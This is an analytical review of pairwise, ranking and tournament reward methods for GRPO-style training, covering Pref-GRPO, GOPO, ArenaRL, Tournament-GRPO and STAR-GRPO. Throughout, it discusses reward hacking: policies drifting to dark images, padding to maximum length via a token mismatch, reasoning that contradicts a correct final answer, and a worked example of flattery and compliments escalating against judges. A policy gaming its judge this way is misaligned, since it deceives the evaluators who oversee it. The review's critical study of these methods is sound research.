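Reinforcement learning removed most of the judge's position bias on average, and the judge ended up preferring the first text about half the time. This average can hide bias on individual pairs, because a judge that favours whichever text comes first in half of the pairs and whichever comes second in the other half also averages 50%.

The experiment can't show whether the comparison itself caused the difference in results, because the two policies also learned through different algorithms and from different reward models. The reward models were trained on different data, and only one of them wrote critiques.

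### Win rates and the drift towards dark images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the comparison from the reward model in an experiment with FLUX.1-dev, which produces images from written descriptions. Their results may therefore not carry over to language models. The model generated eight images for each description. A judge compared every pair, and each image's reward was its win rate against the other seven. GRPO then turned the win rates into advantages in the usual way.

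When Wang and colleagues trained the same generator on scores from the pointwise reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising, but the images gradually became unnaturally dark. With another pointwise model, HPSv2, the colours became far too strong after about 160 steps. Training on win rates from the pairwise judge caused neither problem.

The improvement could have come from a better pairwise judge, so the researchers ran another test in which they kept UnifiedReward and changed only how they used its scores. They scored each image separately, counted an image as beating another if its score was higher, and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift towards dark images became much weaker even though the reward model was the same, so a better reward model was not the only cause of the improvement.

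The two changes contribute differently to the benchmark results. UniGenBench, which the same team built, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements. GenEval, an older benchmark, tests whether an image shows the right objects in the right colours and positions.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 |
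| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 |

Converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and replacing the reward model with the pairwise judge added another 5.14. So most of the gain in following the description came with the new judge, although the conversion did much to reduce the darkness.

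In the last column, the policy trained directly on UnifiedReward's scores has the lowest score of the three trained policies. This doesn't fit a simple account of reward hacking, in which a policy that games UnifiedReward should get a high score from it. The policy also did better than the untrained model on both benchmarks. The evidence for the drift and its reduction is therefore mainly the sample images. They show a real change in style, but the paper gives no measurement of how dark the images became across the whole test set.

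Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to what they call an illusory advantage. A pointwise model gives similar images almost the same score, and GRPO then inflates the trivial differences when it divides by the standard deviation. They argue that using win rates, which are spread between 0 and 1, prevents this amplification.

The wider spread can't be the whole explanation. Suppose four images score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Their win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread in both cases.

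Converting scores to win rates matters when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the best image scores 3.40 instead of 3.13, its advantage rises to 1.73 and the other three images all get negative advantages, between −0.50 and −0.66. Win rates don't depend on the size of the lead, so the advantages remain −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. An image that gets an unusually high score, perhaps for being very dark, then has less influence on the update. This is a plausible reason for the weaker drift, though the researchers did not test it. The dark image still ranks first and training still reinforces it, so the ablation alone can't show whether comparison reduces reward hacking in general.

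In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with pointwise scores. This shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not that it would tolerate a consistent bias in the judge.

### The cost of comparing every pair

A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Eight images make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. The table lists the work each method needs for 16 responses to one prompt.

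| Method | What it compares a response with | Judge or reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | Reference from the starting model | 16, plus 1 for each reference |
| Pairwise PPO (Xu and colleagues) | Fixed anchor, in both orders | 32 |
| BRPO | One random response from the group | 15 per vote |
| Pref-GRPO | Every other response in the group | 120, or 240 in both orders |

In practice, the delay grew more slowly than the number of calls, because the judge can process many pairs at once. With groups of 16, Wang and colleagues needed 7.5 times as many calls per training step for win rates as for pointwise scores (480 instead of 64), but computing the rewards took 22 seconds instead of 5. With their usual groups of eight, it took 7 seconds instead of 3. They reserved four graphics processors for the judge, and a judge that writes long critiques of long texts could take much longer.

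The number of calls also suggests that the judge saw each pair in only one order. Each step used 480 calls for four groups of 16 responses, which is exactly one call per pair.

Showing each pair in only one order can badly distort win rates. Suppose four images are equally good, the judge always picks the image shown first, and the program always shows the earlier image in the group first. The first image then wins all three comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. GRPO gives them advantages from 1.34 down to −1.34. The policy can't exploit this bias because it doesn't control where its images appear, but the false differences slow learning. If the program shows each pair in both orders and averages the verdicts, every comparison is a tie and all four advantages are zero. Random placement removes the systematic preference for earlier images without extra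 comparisons, but it leaves noise in each group. Tournament schemes reduce the number of comparisons. A knockout among 16 responses, for example, needs only 15.

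## Rewards from rankings and tournaments

Ranking a group of responses by comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, but other methods take less. A program can sort the scores already given by a pointwise reward model, or a judge can read the whole group in one call. A tournament can also rank the responses by comparing each with only a few others. The training program then turns the order into a reward for each response, and how it does this also affects what the policy learns.

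### Keeping the order and dropping the gaps

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, start from the way reward models learn. Bradley–Terry training fits a model to choices between two responses, so they trust its ordering more than the size of the gaps between its scores. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts the responses by their scores and replaces GRPO's advantage with

A = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

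where G is the group size and rank 1 is the best response. In a group of eight, the advantages fall from 2 to −2 in equal steps of 0.57. The best response gets 2 whether it leads by 3 points or by 0.01.

However, a larger gap in reward predicts a clearer human preference, and GOPO discards this information along with any errors in the scale.

Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model to write summaries, chat and follow instructions. With the eight-billion-parameter model on summaries, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. GPT-5 compared the two methods' summaries at matching steps and picked GOPO's in 52% to 61% of cases. On chat prompts, the range was 46% to 59%. The low end of that range is inconsistent with the paper's statement that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win wherever training stops.

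Part of GOPO's speed may come from its larger advantages. GRPO's normalisation would give eight evenly spaced ranks advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, so GOPO's are about 1.3 times as large. This weakens the KL penalty by about a quarter relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues link GOPO's larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence. A run that used ranks at GRPO's usual scale would separate the effect of ranking from that of larger advantages.

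The experiments measured speed and quality but did not test for reward hacking. The reward curves come from the reward model used in training, so a policy that learned to exploit that model sooner would also produce a higher curve. The GPT-5 comparisons are better evidence of quality, but they can't rule out tricks that work on both the reward model and GPT-5.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, propose a similar method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For tasks without a verifier, the best response gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They mainly argue that a reward model's scores have no upper or lower limit, so changes in their range can make training unstable. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which already cancels a change of scale that affects the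 whole group, so the argument applies fully only to versions without that division.

Niu and colleagues trained a small model on writing tasks and tested it on WritingBench. Replacing scores from the reward model Skywork with ranks based on those scores raised the result from 72.88 to 73.64, and the same change with another reward model, URM, raised it from 73.12 to 74.71. When they replaced these pointwise models with their own Ranking Reward Model, which ranks four responses together, the result rose to 81.33. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with images, where converting scores to win rates helped a little and a new judge helped much more.

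The jump doesn't establish that reading responses together is better, because the Ranking Reward Model was also trained on different data. A high WritingBench score also isn't good evidence against gaming, since Jia and colleagues found that the benchmark rewarded a policy whose responses had turned into gibberish.

The Ranking Reward Model also compares responses only within subgroups. It ranks a group of eight as two separate subgroups of four, so the best of four weak responses gets the same initial rank as the best of four strong ones.

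### Adding ranks to a verifier

When a verifier is available, Niu and colleagues use the rank as a small bonus:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / own rank − 1)

A response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a bonus for its rank in the group. The bonus is calculated with tanh, a curve that levels off at 1. In a group of eight, the top response gets almost 0.1 extra, the fifth gets 0.054 and the last gets nothing, so the bonus is too small for a wrong answer to overtake a correct one.

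The bonus lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In one of the paper's runs, such groups grew to more than 60% of the total. But GRPO's normalisation would turn even these small bonuses into large advantages, and in a group of eight correct answers, the weaker half would be discouraged. Niu and colleagues therefore don't let a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001 or a wrong answer's rise above 0.001.

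The ranking puts correct answers before wrong ones, and shorter correct answers before longer ones, in bands of 2,048 tokens. The reward model's preference determines the order only among correct answers in the same band and among wrong answers. This limits how much a policy can gain from a reward model that favours long answers.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy averaged 55.4 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles it averaged 24.8, compared with 12.5. Niu and colleagues tracked the range of the rewards during training, which bears on stability, but they didn't test whether the policy exploited the ranking model.

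### Judges that read the whole group

OpenPipe's *RULER* is a reward function for training agents. It sends all the rollouts for a task to a language-model judge in one call, after removing any opening text they share. The judge comments on each rollout and gives it a score between 0 and 1, and GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

RULER therefore produces scores, although the judge sees the competing attempts when scoring. The gaps between scores still affect the advantages after GRPO normalises within the group, so RULER's documentation isn't quite right that this normalisation makes only the ranking matter. In the documentation's example, three attempts at a joke score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the middle joke had scored 0.8, the order would be the same but the advantages would be 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40.

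Scoring each group in one call keeps the number of judge calls low, but the judge has to keep track of every rollout at once. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. OpenPipe, which developed RULER, reports that policies trained with it slightly outperformed those trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. That comparison covers final performance, not whether the policies gamed their rewards.

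Groupwise Ranking Reward, the method in *Prioritizing the Best*, also needs only one judge call per group, but a rule-based verifier checks the answers first. The judge then sorts the correct responses into tiers. Each correct response gets a score equal to the share of the other correct responses that it beats, with a tie counting as half. Its total reward is 1 for being correct, plus its score minus the average score of the correct responses.

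Suppose four of eight responses, A to D, are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the wrong answers get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 1.79 for A, 0.89 for B and C, 0 for D, and −0.89 for each wrong answer, so training does not reinforce D even though it is correct. If all eight answers were correct, the lowest-ranked ones would get negative advantages, which RLRR's limits prevent almost entirely.

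The researchers ran each judging method four times on the same responses, using 500 prompts with eight responses each. The ranking method's rewards had a variance of 0.016 across runs, compared with 0.026 for pointwise scores. This may overstate the ranking method's advantage, because a response that fails the verifier always gets a ranking reward of zero and so adds no variance. If half the responses failed and the average included them, the variance among the others would be about 0.032. The test measured only the stability of the rewards and did not test for bias or gaming.

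A separate test in *Prioritizing the Best* comes closest to measuring gaming in these ranking and tournament studies. A seven-billion-parameter policy model answered questions about images, and sometimes its final answer was correct although its reasoning supported a different one. In one case, the reasoning arrived at −11 but the final answer was 10, which earned the full reward. The table gives the percentage of the 2,500 test questions on which another judge found this kind of mismatch.

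| Training reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0 | 1.7 |
| Correct answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Correct answer and process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 |
| Correct answer and pointwise judge | 53.8 | 1.5 |
| Correct answer and groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 |

Rewarding only the answer more than tripled the rate of mismatches. Adding a pointwise judge of the reasoning brought the rate back down to 1.5%, and the ranking lowered it by another 0.3 percentage points, or about eight questions. So nearly all the improvement on this measure came from judging the reasoning rather than from comparing responses. The ranking had a clearer advantage in accuracy.

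The formula for converting ranks to rewards made little difference here. The researchers tried four, including one in which the reward falls exponentially with rank. With these formulas, between 53.2% and 54.7% of questions received a correct answer with consistent reasoning, compared with 52.3% for the pointwise judge.

### When judge noise hides the differences

In *ArenaRL* (January 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a different reason for replacing scores. They train agents to plan trips and write research reports. On these tasks, a policy's attempts become more alike as it improves, so a pointwise judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. If the judge's score for the same attempt also varies by about 0.1 between runs, the order within the group is largely random, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies the noise. Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse.

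The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. It illustrates the mechanism with rollouts for one query, where the noise from repeated scoring was about as large as the differences between rollouts. It gives no comparable noise figure for its pairwise judge, which may also be unreliable when two plans are nearly equal in quality.

ArenaRL's judge reads two rollouts together, including the reasoning, the use of tools and the final answer. It scores each pair in both orders to offset position bias. The main design, a seeded single-elimination tournament, works like this for a group of eight:

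1. The policy produces one rollout by always choosing the most probable next token. This rollout is the anchor. It samples the other seven at random.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, and the scores from these comparisons determine the seeding.
3. The top seed plays the bottom seed, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Winners advance until one rollout remains.
4. Rollouts that survive longer rank higher. Average scores from the matches separate those that went out in the same round.
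5. The best rollout gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, with equal steps between them. GRPO then computes the advantages.

Seeding keeps strong rollouts apart in the early rounds. With a random draw, the best two of eight rollouts meet in the first round one time in seven. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best then ranks no higher than fifth and gets a reward of at most 0.43, instead of the 0.86 for second place. With correct seeding, the two can meet only in the final.

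Zhang and colleagues compared this design with four others in training runs with groups of eight rollouts. A Swiss-system tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds and pairs rollouts with equal records. Double elimination removes a rollout after two defeats, and a round robin compares every pair. The last column shows how often judges preferred the trained policy's travel plan to a reference plan, excluding ties. Each comparison takes two judgments, one for each order of the pair.

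| Design | Comparisons, group of 8 | Comparisons, group of 16 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Full round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The seeded bracket came within 0.4 points of the round robin with half the comparisons, and with groups of 16 it would need only a quarter. But the test had only 250 tasks, so a win rate of about a third has a standard error of roughly 3 points, which is too large to reliably separate the seeded bracket from the round robin or even from double elimination. According to the paper's abstract, the bracket estimates advantages nearly as accurately as the round robin, but the table measures the quality of the trained policies, which is only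 indirect evidence for that claim.

### ArenaRL's results

The main experiments used groups of 16 for travel planning and writing, and 8 for research reports. Training always started from a model already trained on worked examples. All figures except the writing scores are percentages.

| Training | Travel: win rate | Research: valid answers | Research: win rate among valid answers | Writing: average score |
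|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 16.4 | 32 | 16.7 | 72.2 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4 | 17 | 25.2 | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 99 | 64.3 | 80.3 |

The gaps are large, especially on research reports, where GRPO's policy usually ran out of space before it produced an answer. Its 25.2% win rate there is based on only about 17 reports.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tournament, because ArenaRL's judge read the whole rollout while the pointwise judge read only the final answer. On the travel and research tasks, the evaluation also covered reasoning and tool use, so ArenaRL's policy had trained on more of what the evaluators would grade. A pointwise judge that read the same material would be a fairer baseline. In *Prioritizing the Best*, letting a pointwise judge read the reasoning removed most of the mismatches.

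The reported win rates on these tasks average the results from two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, which was also the training judge. Zhang and colleagues found that people agreed with the language models' verdicts 73.9% of the time, and they take this as a sign that the policy hadn't simply adapted to its training judge. The agreement is somewhat reassuring about quality, but an overall rate can hide a specific habit that language models rate highly and people don't.

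ArenaRL also needs large groups to perform best. Its win rate on travel planning rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. The study measured final quality throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pointwise scoring is prone to length bias, but they didn't check whether either policy had learned to exploit its judge.

### A repeated tournament, step by step

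Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, published in May, drop the seeding and play several random tournaments instead. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the web and writes long answers to research questions. Each question has a rubric of five to seven criteria, which GPT-4o wrote before training. With a group of eight and matches between two responses, the method works as follows:

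1. The program shuffles the responses and forms four pairs.
2. For each pair, the judge reads the question, the rubric and both responses, and picks a winner. The winner gets one point and advances.
3. The program shuffles the four winners into two new pairs. The winners of those pairs meet in a final, and every win earns another point.
4. The program repeats the tournament M times, starting with all eight responses each time, and adds up the points.
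5. It subtracts the group's lowest total from each response's total and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest totals. The rewards then run from 0 to 1.
6. It adds 1 if the response has the required format, and GRPO computes the advantages.

After a single tournament, the champion has 3 points, the other finalist has 2, the losing semi-finalists have 1 each and the remaining four have 0. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and if every response has the right format, the advantages are 2.02, 1.07, 0.12 and −0.83. A strong response that meets the champion in the first round gets the same −0.83 as the worst response in the group. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the effect of luck.

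Repeating the tournament also averages out some of the judge's inconsistency, which an example in the paper suggests is substantial. In a group of eight responses that played two tournaments, the highest total was 3 points. Winning a tournament earns 3 points, so the two tournaments must have had different champions, and each champion must have lost in the first round of the other tournament. A judge that ranked the responses consistently would have produced the same champion both times, whatever the draw.

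Yang and colleagues also tested matches among four responses, in which the judge picks two winners. Two matches reduce eight responses to four, and a third picks the final two. The tournament then takes three judge calls instead of seven, but each call covers twice as many responses.

### Results on Deep Research Bench

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks that require long reports. The untrained policy scored 32.13. Every result comes from a single training run.

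| Tournaments per group (M) | Pairs: first epoch | Pairs: second epoch | Fours: first epoch | Fours: second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

After two epochs, or passes through the training data, the best tournament scored 55.09. Exhaustive pairwise comparison, which used win rates over all 28 pairs, scored 50.57. GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises parts of the reward separately, scored 50.71 with absolute scores for each criterion. Plain GRPO scored 41.20 with a separate score for each criterion and 32.14 with one overall judge score.

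The paper's method scored 4.38 points higher than GDPO, the strongest baseline. The abstract gives the gain over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, but that is the gain over pairwise comparison, which scored slightly lower than GDPO. GDPO's result also shows that absolute scores can do as well as exhaustive comparison on this task, depending on how the training program combines them.

Repeating the tournament more times should make the ranking more reliable, but it didn't steadily improve the policy. After the second epoch, three tournaments gave the worst result in both designs. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training. Random variation between runs is a simpler explanation, because nothing in the method would make three tournaments worse than both two and four.

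If variation between runs is this large, picking the best of ten settings exaggerates the advantage of tournaments. The ten second-epoch scores average 51.8, only about 1.1 points above GDPO, and four are below both GDPO and pairwise comparison. Tournaments may still be better, but several runs of one setting chosen in advance would give a more reliable estimate of the gain.

### Checking with another judge

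Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the training verdicts and also graded the results in the table, so a policy could have scored well by learning that model's preferences. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, grade some of the policies from the end of the first epoch.

| Policy after the first epoch | Training judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.13 | 14.12 |
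| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Exhaustive pairwise | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Fours, 1 tournament | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Fours, 2 tournaments | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Fours, 3 tournaments | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Fours, 4 tournaments | 49.90 | 43.06 |

All four tournament policies beat every baseline under the new judge, so the gains don't come only from fitting the training judge. The two judges ranked the settings in broadly similar ways, with two and four tournaments ahead of one and three. However, both judges are Qwen models and may share biases, and the new judge didn't grade the second-epoch policies that produced the main result.

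The researchers graded the same policies three times and describe the improvements as stable because the scores barely changed. Repeated grading measures only the consistency of the evaluation, not how much the result would change if they trained the policy again.

Other experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the judge or trained a smaller policy with three billion parameters. After the second epoch, the best tournament beat plain GRPO by about 8 points with that judge and about 7 with the smaller policy, but these experiments did not include GDPO or pairwise comparison. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, the best tournament scored 52.54, pairwise comparison scored 51.69, and the other three tournament settings scored lower than both.

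All of these tests measured final quality. Yang and colleagues argue that absolute scores may encourage a policy to satisfy the criteria that are easiest to judge, but they didn't measure this. The result for GRPO with one overall score fell from 38.60 after the first epoch to 32.14 after the second. This could be due to reward hacking, but without a record of the training reward, it could equally be an ordinary training failure.

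### Judge calls and training time

The number of judge calls gives only a rough idea of what a tournament costs. Yang and colleagues report these figures for the first epoch, with matches between pairs:

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours |
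| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours |
| Exhaustive pairwise | 28 | 88.6 hours |

Pointwise scoring takes eight calls if the judge gives each response one overall score, and 40 to 56 if it scores five to seven criteria separately.

The paper bases its claim of a saving on the setting with three tournaments, which used 25% fewer calls than exhaustive comparison and scored 6 points higher after the first epoch. After the second epoch, it scored almost 3 points lower. The settings that scored best after the second epoch saved little or nothing in judging. Four tournaments that compare reports in pairs need 28 calls, the same as exhaustive comparison. Eight tournaments that compare reports four at a time need 24 calls, but the judge reads 96 long reports per question instead of 56.

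A single tournament also took five times as long as pointwise scoring, even though it used one fewer call, while each further tournament added only three to five hours. The number of calls therefore can't explain most of the extra time. Each tournament round has to wait for the previous one, and the policies may have written longer reports or searched more, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

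## Does comparison resist gaming? The argument tested

The tournament studies measured how good the trained policies were, not how far those policies had learned to exploit their judges. The claim that comparison resists gaming therefore rests largely on reasoning, which has four premises:

1. A judge that compares responses needs no calibrated scale.
2. A comparison limits how much any one response can earn.
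3. The opponents improve along with the policy, so the policy can't meet a fixed threshold once and for all.
4. Judges compare more reliably than they score.

All four claims are partly true. But the first three concern how a judge's preferences are converted into a reward, and a policy can exploit a judge's wrong preferences however they are converted.

### Doing without a calibrated scale

A pointwise judge has to choose between scores such as 7 and 8, and it may use these numbers differently from one prompt to the next. A judge that only picks the better of two responses avoids this problem, but GRPO already removes most of it, because shifting or stretching all the scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

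Suppose four responses score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. It gives the same advantages to scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which are forty times as spread out. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates in both groups are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These also produce the same advantages, so using win rates alone does not stop GRPO from amplifying small differences.

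Whenever the rewards in a group differ, dividing by their standard deviation makes the squared advantages average exactly 1, whether the rewards are scores or win rates. This weakens the main argument for Pref-GRPO, which trains an image generator on win rates. Wang and colleagues derive that the size of an update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, so tightly clustered scores should cause outsized updates. Their derivation holds each score's distance from the mean fixed while the standard deviation shrinks, but the standard deviation is the typical size of those distances, so the distances shrink with it.

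Wang and colleagues also observe that training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner than training on UnifiedReward, and that HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered. Clustering can't be the cause by itself, because multiplying every HPSv2 score by ten would spread the scores out but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged.

A better version of the argument concerns noise in the judge's scores. If they vary by about 0.01 at random, the order of the first group above is mostly due to chance, while the order of the second is reliable. Comparison helps in the first group only if the judge can order near-equal responses more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them, so the argument depends on the fourth premise.

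In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, win rates make the amplification worse. Dr. GRPO would give the first group advantages of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 from its scores, but 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 from its win rates. A developer who mainly wants to stop trivial differences from driving the updates could keep the scores and drop the division. Wang and colleagues reply that smaller advantages only weaken the updates, which still push the policy toward unreliable increases in score. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to win rates that rank the responses in the same order.

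### Limiting what one response can earn

Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. Converting scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 to win rates lowers the best response's advantage from 1.70 to 1.34.

Win rates protect honest responses when one member of the group exploits the reward. Suppose four honest responses score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best gets an advantage of 1.34. If a response that fools the reward model replaces the weakest one and scores 5, the best honest response's advantage drops to −0.53, and training discourages it. With win rates, its advantage is 0.45. But the response that fools the reward model still ranks first, so training continues to reinforce it.

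A bias can also leave win rates unchanged if it is smaller than the differences in quality. If four responses deserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a confident tone adds 0.1 to the third, the order and the win rates stay the same. With scores, the third response's advantage would rise from −0.45 to −0.12. This supports the claim by Wang and colleagues that comparison is robust to small biases, as long as the responses differ clearly in quality. When they are almost equally good, the same 0.1 decides every comparison that involves the confident response. A policy's responses tend to become more alike during training, so this protection is likely to weaken in the later stages, when the policy has had time to find tricks.

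*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a single undeserved reward distorts the rest of its group. Suppose seven of eight responses earn 0 and the eighth earns an undeserved positive reward. Whatever the size of that reward, the advantages are 2.65 for the eighth response and −0.38 for each of the others, as with the wrongly accepted answer described earlier. Win rates give the same result because the other seven responses tie with one another.

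Multiplying the suspect response's advantage by a small weight, say 0.1, reduces its influence but leaves the other seven advantages at −0.38, so those responses are still penalized without justification. The table shows the effect of applying the weight at different points in the calculation.

| Use of the weight of 0.1 | Suspect response | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (plain GRPO) | 2.65 | −0.38 |
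| Multiplies the finished advantage | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| Also enters the mean and standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | At most 0.10 | At most 0.014 in size |

STAR-GRPO gets its weights by scoring each response twice. If the training score exceeds the second score by an unusual amount, the weight falls:

weight = e^(−λ × max(0, S − q))

To compute S, the method subtracts the normal gap from the gap between the two scores, then divides by the gap's normal spread. The threshold q sets how large a gap the method tolerates, and λ sets how fast the weight falls beyond it. In one experiment, the normal gap was 0, the spread was 0.1, q was 1.645 and λ was 2. If the training judge scored a response 0.3 higher than the second judge did, S was 3 and the weight was about 0.07.

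The method uses these weights to estimate the centre and spread of the group's rewards, with a formula that also limits the influence of extreme values. It then multiplies the advantages by the group's average weight, so the whole update shrinks if all the responses look equally suspect. A ranking can't do this, because it always ranks some response first, even when every response in the group games the reward.

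In that experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers against a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the second score without a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
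| Credited criteria that the independent judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The policy trained with STAR-GRPO scored slightly lower with its training judge and higher with the independent one than the policy trained with plain GRPO, as expected if it had gamed the training judge less. But STAR-GRPO had information from a second judge that plain GRPO lacked. Training GRPO on the average of both judges' scores would provide a fairer baseline and show whether STAR-GRPO's weighting adds anything.

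The other experiment has a similar weakness. A policy learned to exploit a mismatch between its own tokens and the reward model's, and its reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while its responses grew to the maximum length. The STAR-GRPO run avoided this, but it trained on the second score, computed after converting the response into ordinary text. Most of the improvement may come from this change in reward, because the response weights averaged at least 0.98 throughout training. At least one response's weight did fall to about 0.1.

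Tian and colleagues also prove a limit on such checks. A test that uses only one score can't reliably distinguish a deserved reward from an inflated one. If a trick such as flattery raises both judges' scores by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, and no test of the gap can detect the trick better than chance.

### Opponents from the same policy

With a pass mark, a policy can stop improving once every response passes, since all the advantages are then zero. Comparison avoids this because even a group of good responses has a best one. Whether the continuing pressure helps depends on which responses the judge ranks highest.

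Suppose a judge adds 2 points to any answer that flatters the user. A flattering answer of quality 6 then counts as an 8 and beats a plain answer of quality 7. It wins whether the judge scores the two answers separately or compares them side by side, so training reinforces flattery.

As flattery spreads, the opponents become flattering too, and once every response flatters, the bonus cancels out. The policy may still improve in other ways, but nothing removes the habit, as with the confident tone described earlier. A plain answer beats flattering opponents only if it is more than 2 points better, so a plain answer of quality 7 loses to flattering ones of quality 6, and training makes plain answers rarer still.

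The pressure can be worse for a habit that comes in degrees. Suppose each compliment adds 1 point to a response's score. If PAR's logistic reward compares responses with a fixed reference that has no compliments, the first compliment raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.73, but the fifth raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. The reward never levels off like this when responses are compared with the policy's own. Once the typical response contains five compliments, a response with six beats it as easily as a response with one used to beat a response with none.

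The second and third premises therefore conflict. A win rate can't exceed 1 in any group, but a policy can earn that maximum at every step by going slightly further each time. A fixed reference limits the total gain, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes much of that limit, as it does with PAR. In defense of comparison, the same process can also improve accuracy and clarity, but adding another compliment is usually easier than finding a better argument.

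Comparison within a group also hides a warning sign. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with mathematical verifiers, a sudden jump in the training reward showed that the policy had found an exploit. Win rates within a group always average one half, so they don't jump. To see such a change, a developer has to compare the policy with something outside the group, such as a fixed set of answers from another model.

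### Cycles and equilibrium

The strongest theoretical argument for comparison is that some preferences can't be expressed as scores. Suppose a judge compares two responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers the one that is better on two of the three.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences are intransitive. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce them, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

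Scores can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time and A to C 51% of the time, but prefer B to C 99% of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because B wins the most comparisons. A policy trained on these scores moves towards B, even though people prefer A to B more often than not.

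Training on win rates against the policy's own current responses corrects this. B does well at first by beating C. As C disappears and B becomes common, A is compared mostly with B and wins 51% of those comparisons. The policy then moves towards A. This is a form of self-play, in which a policy learns by competing with itself, and it works only because the opponents change.

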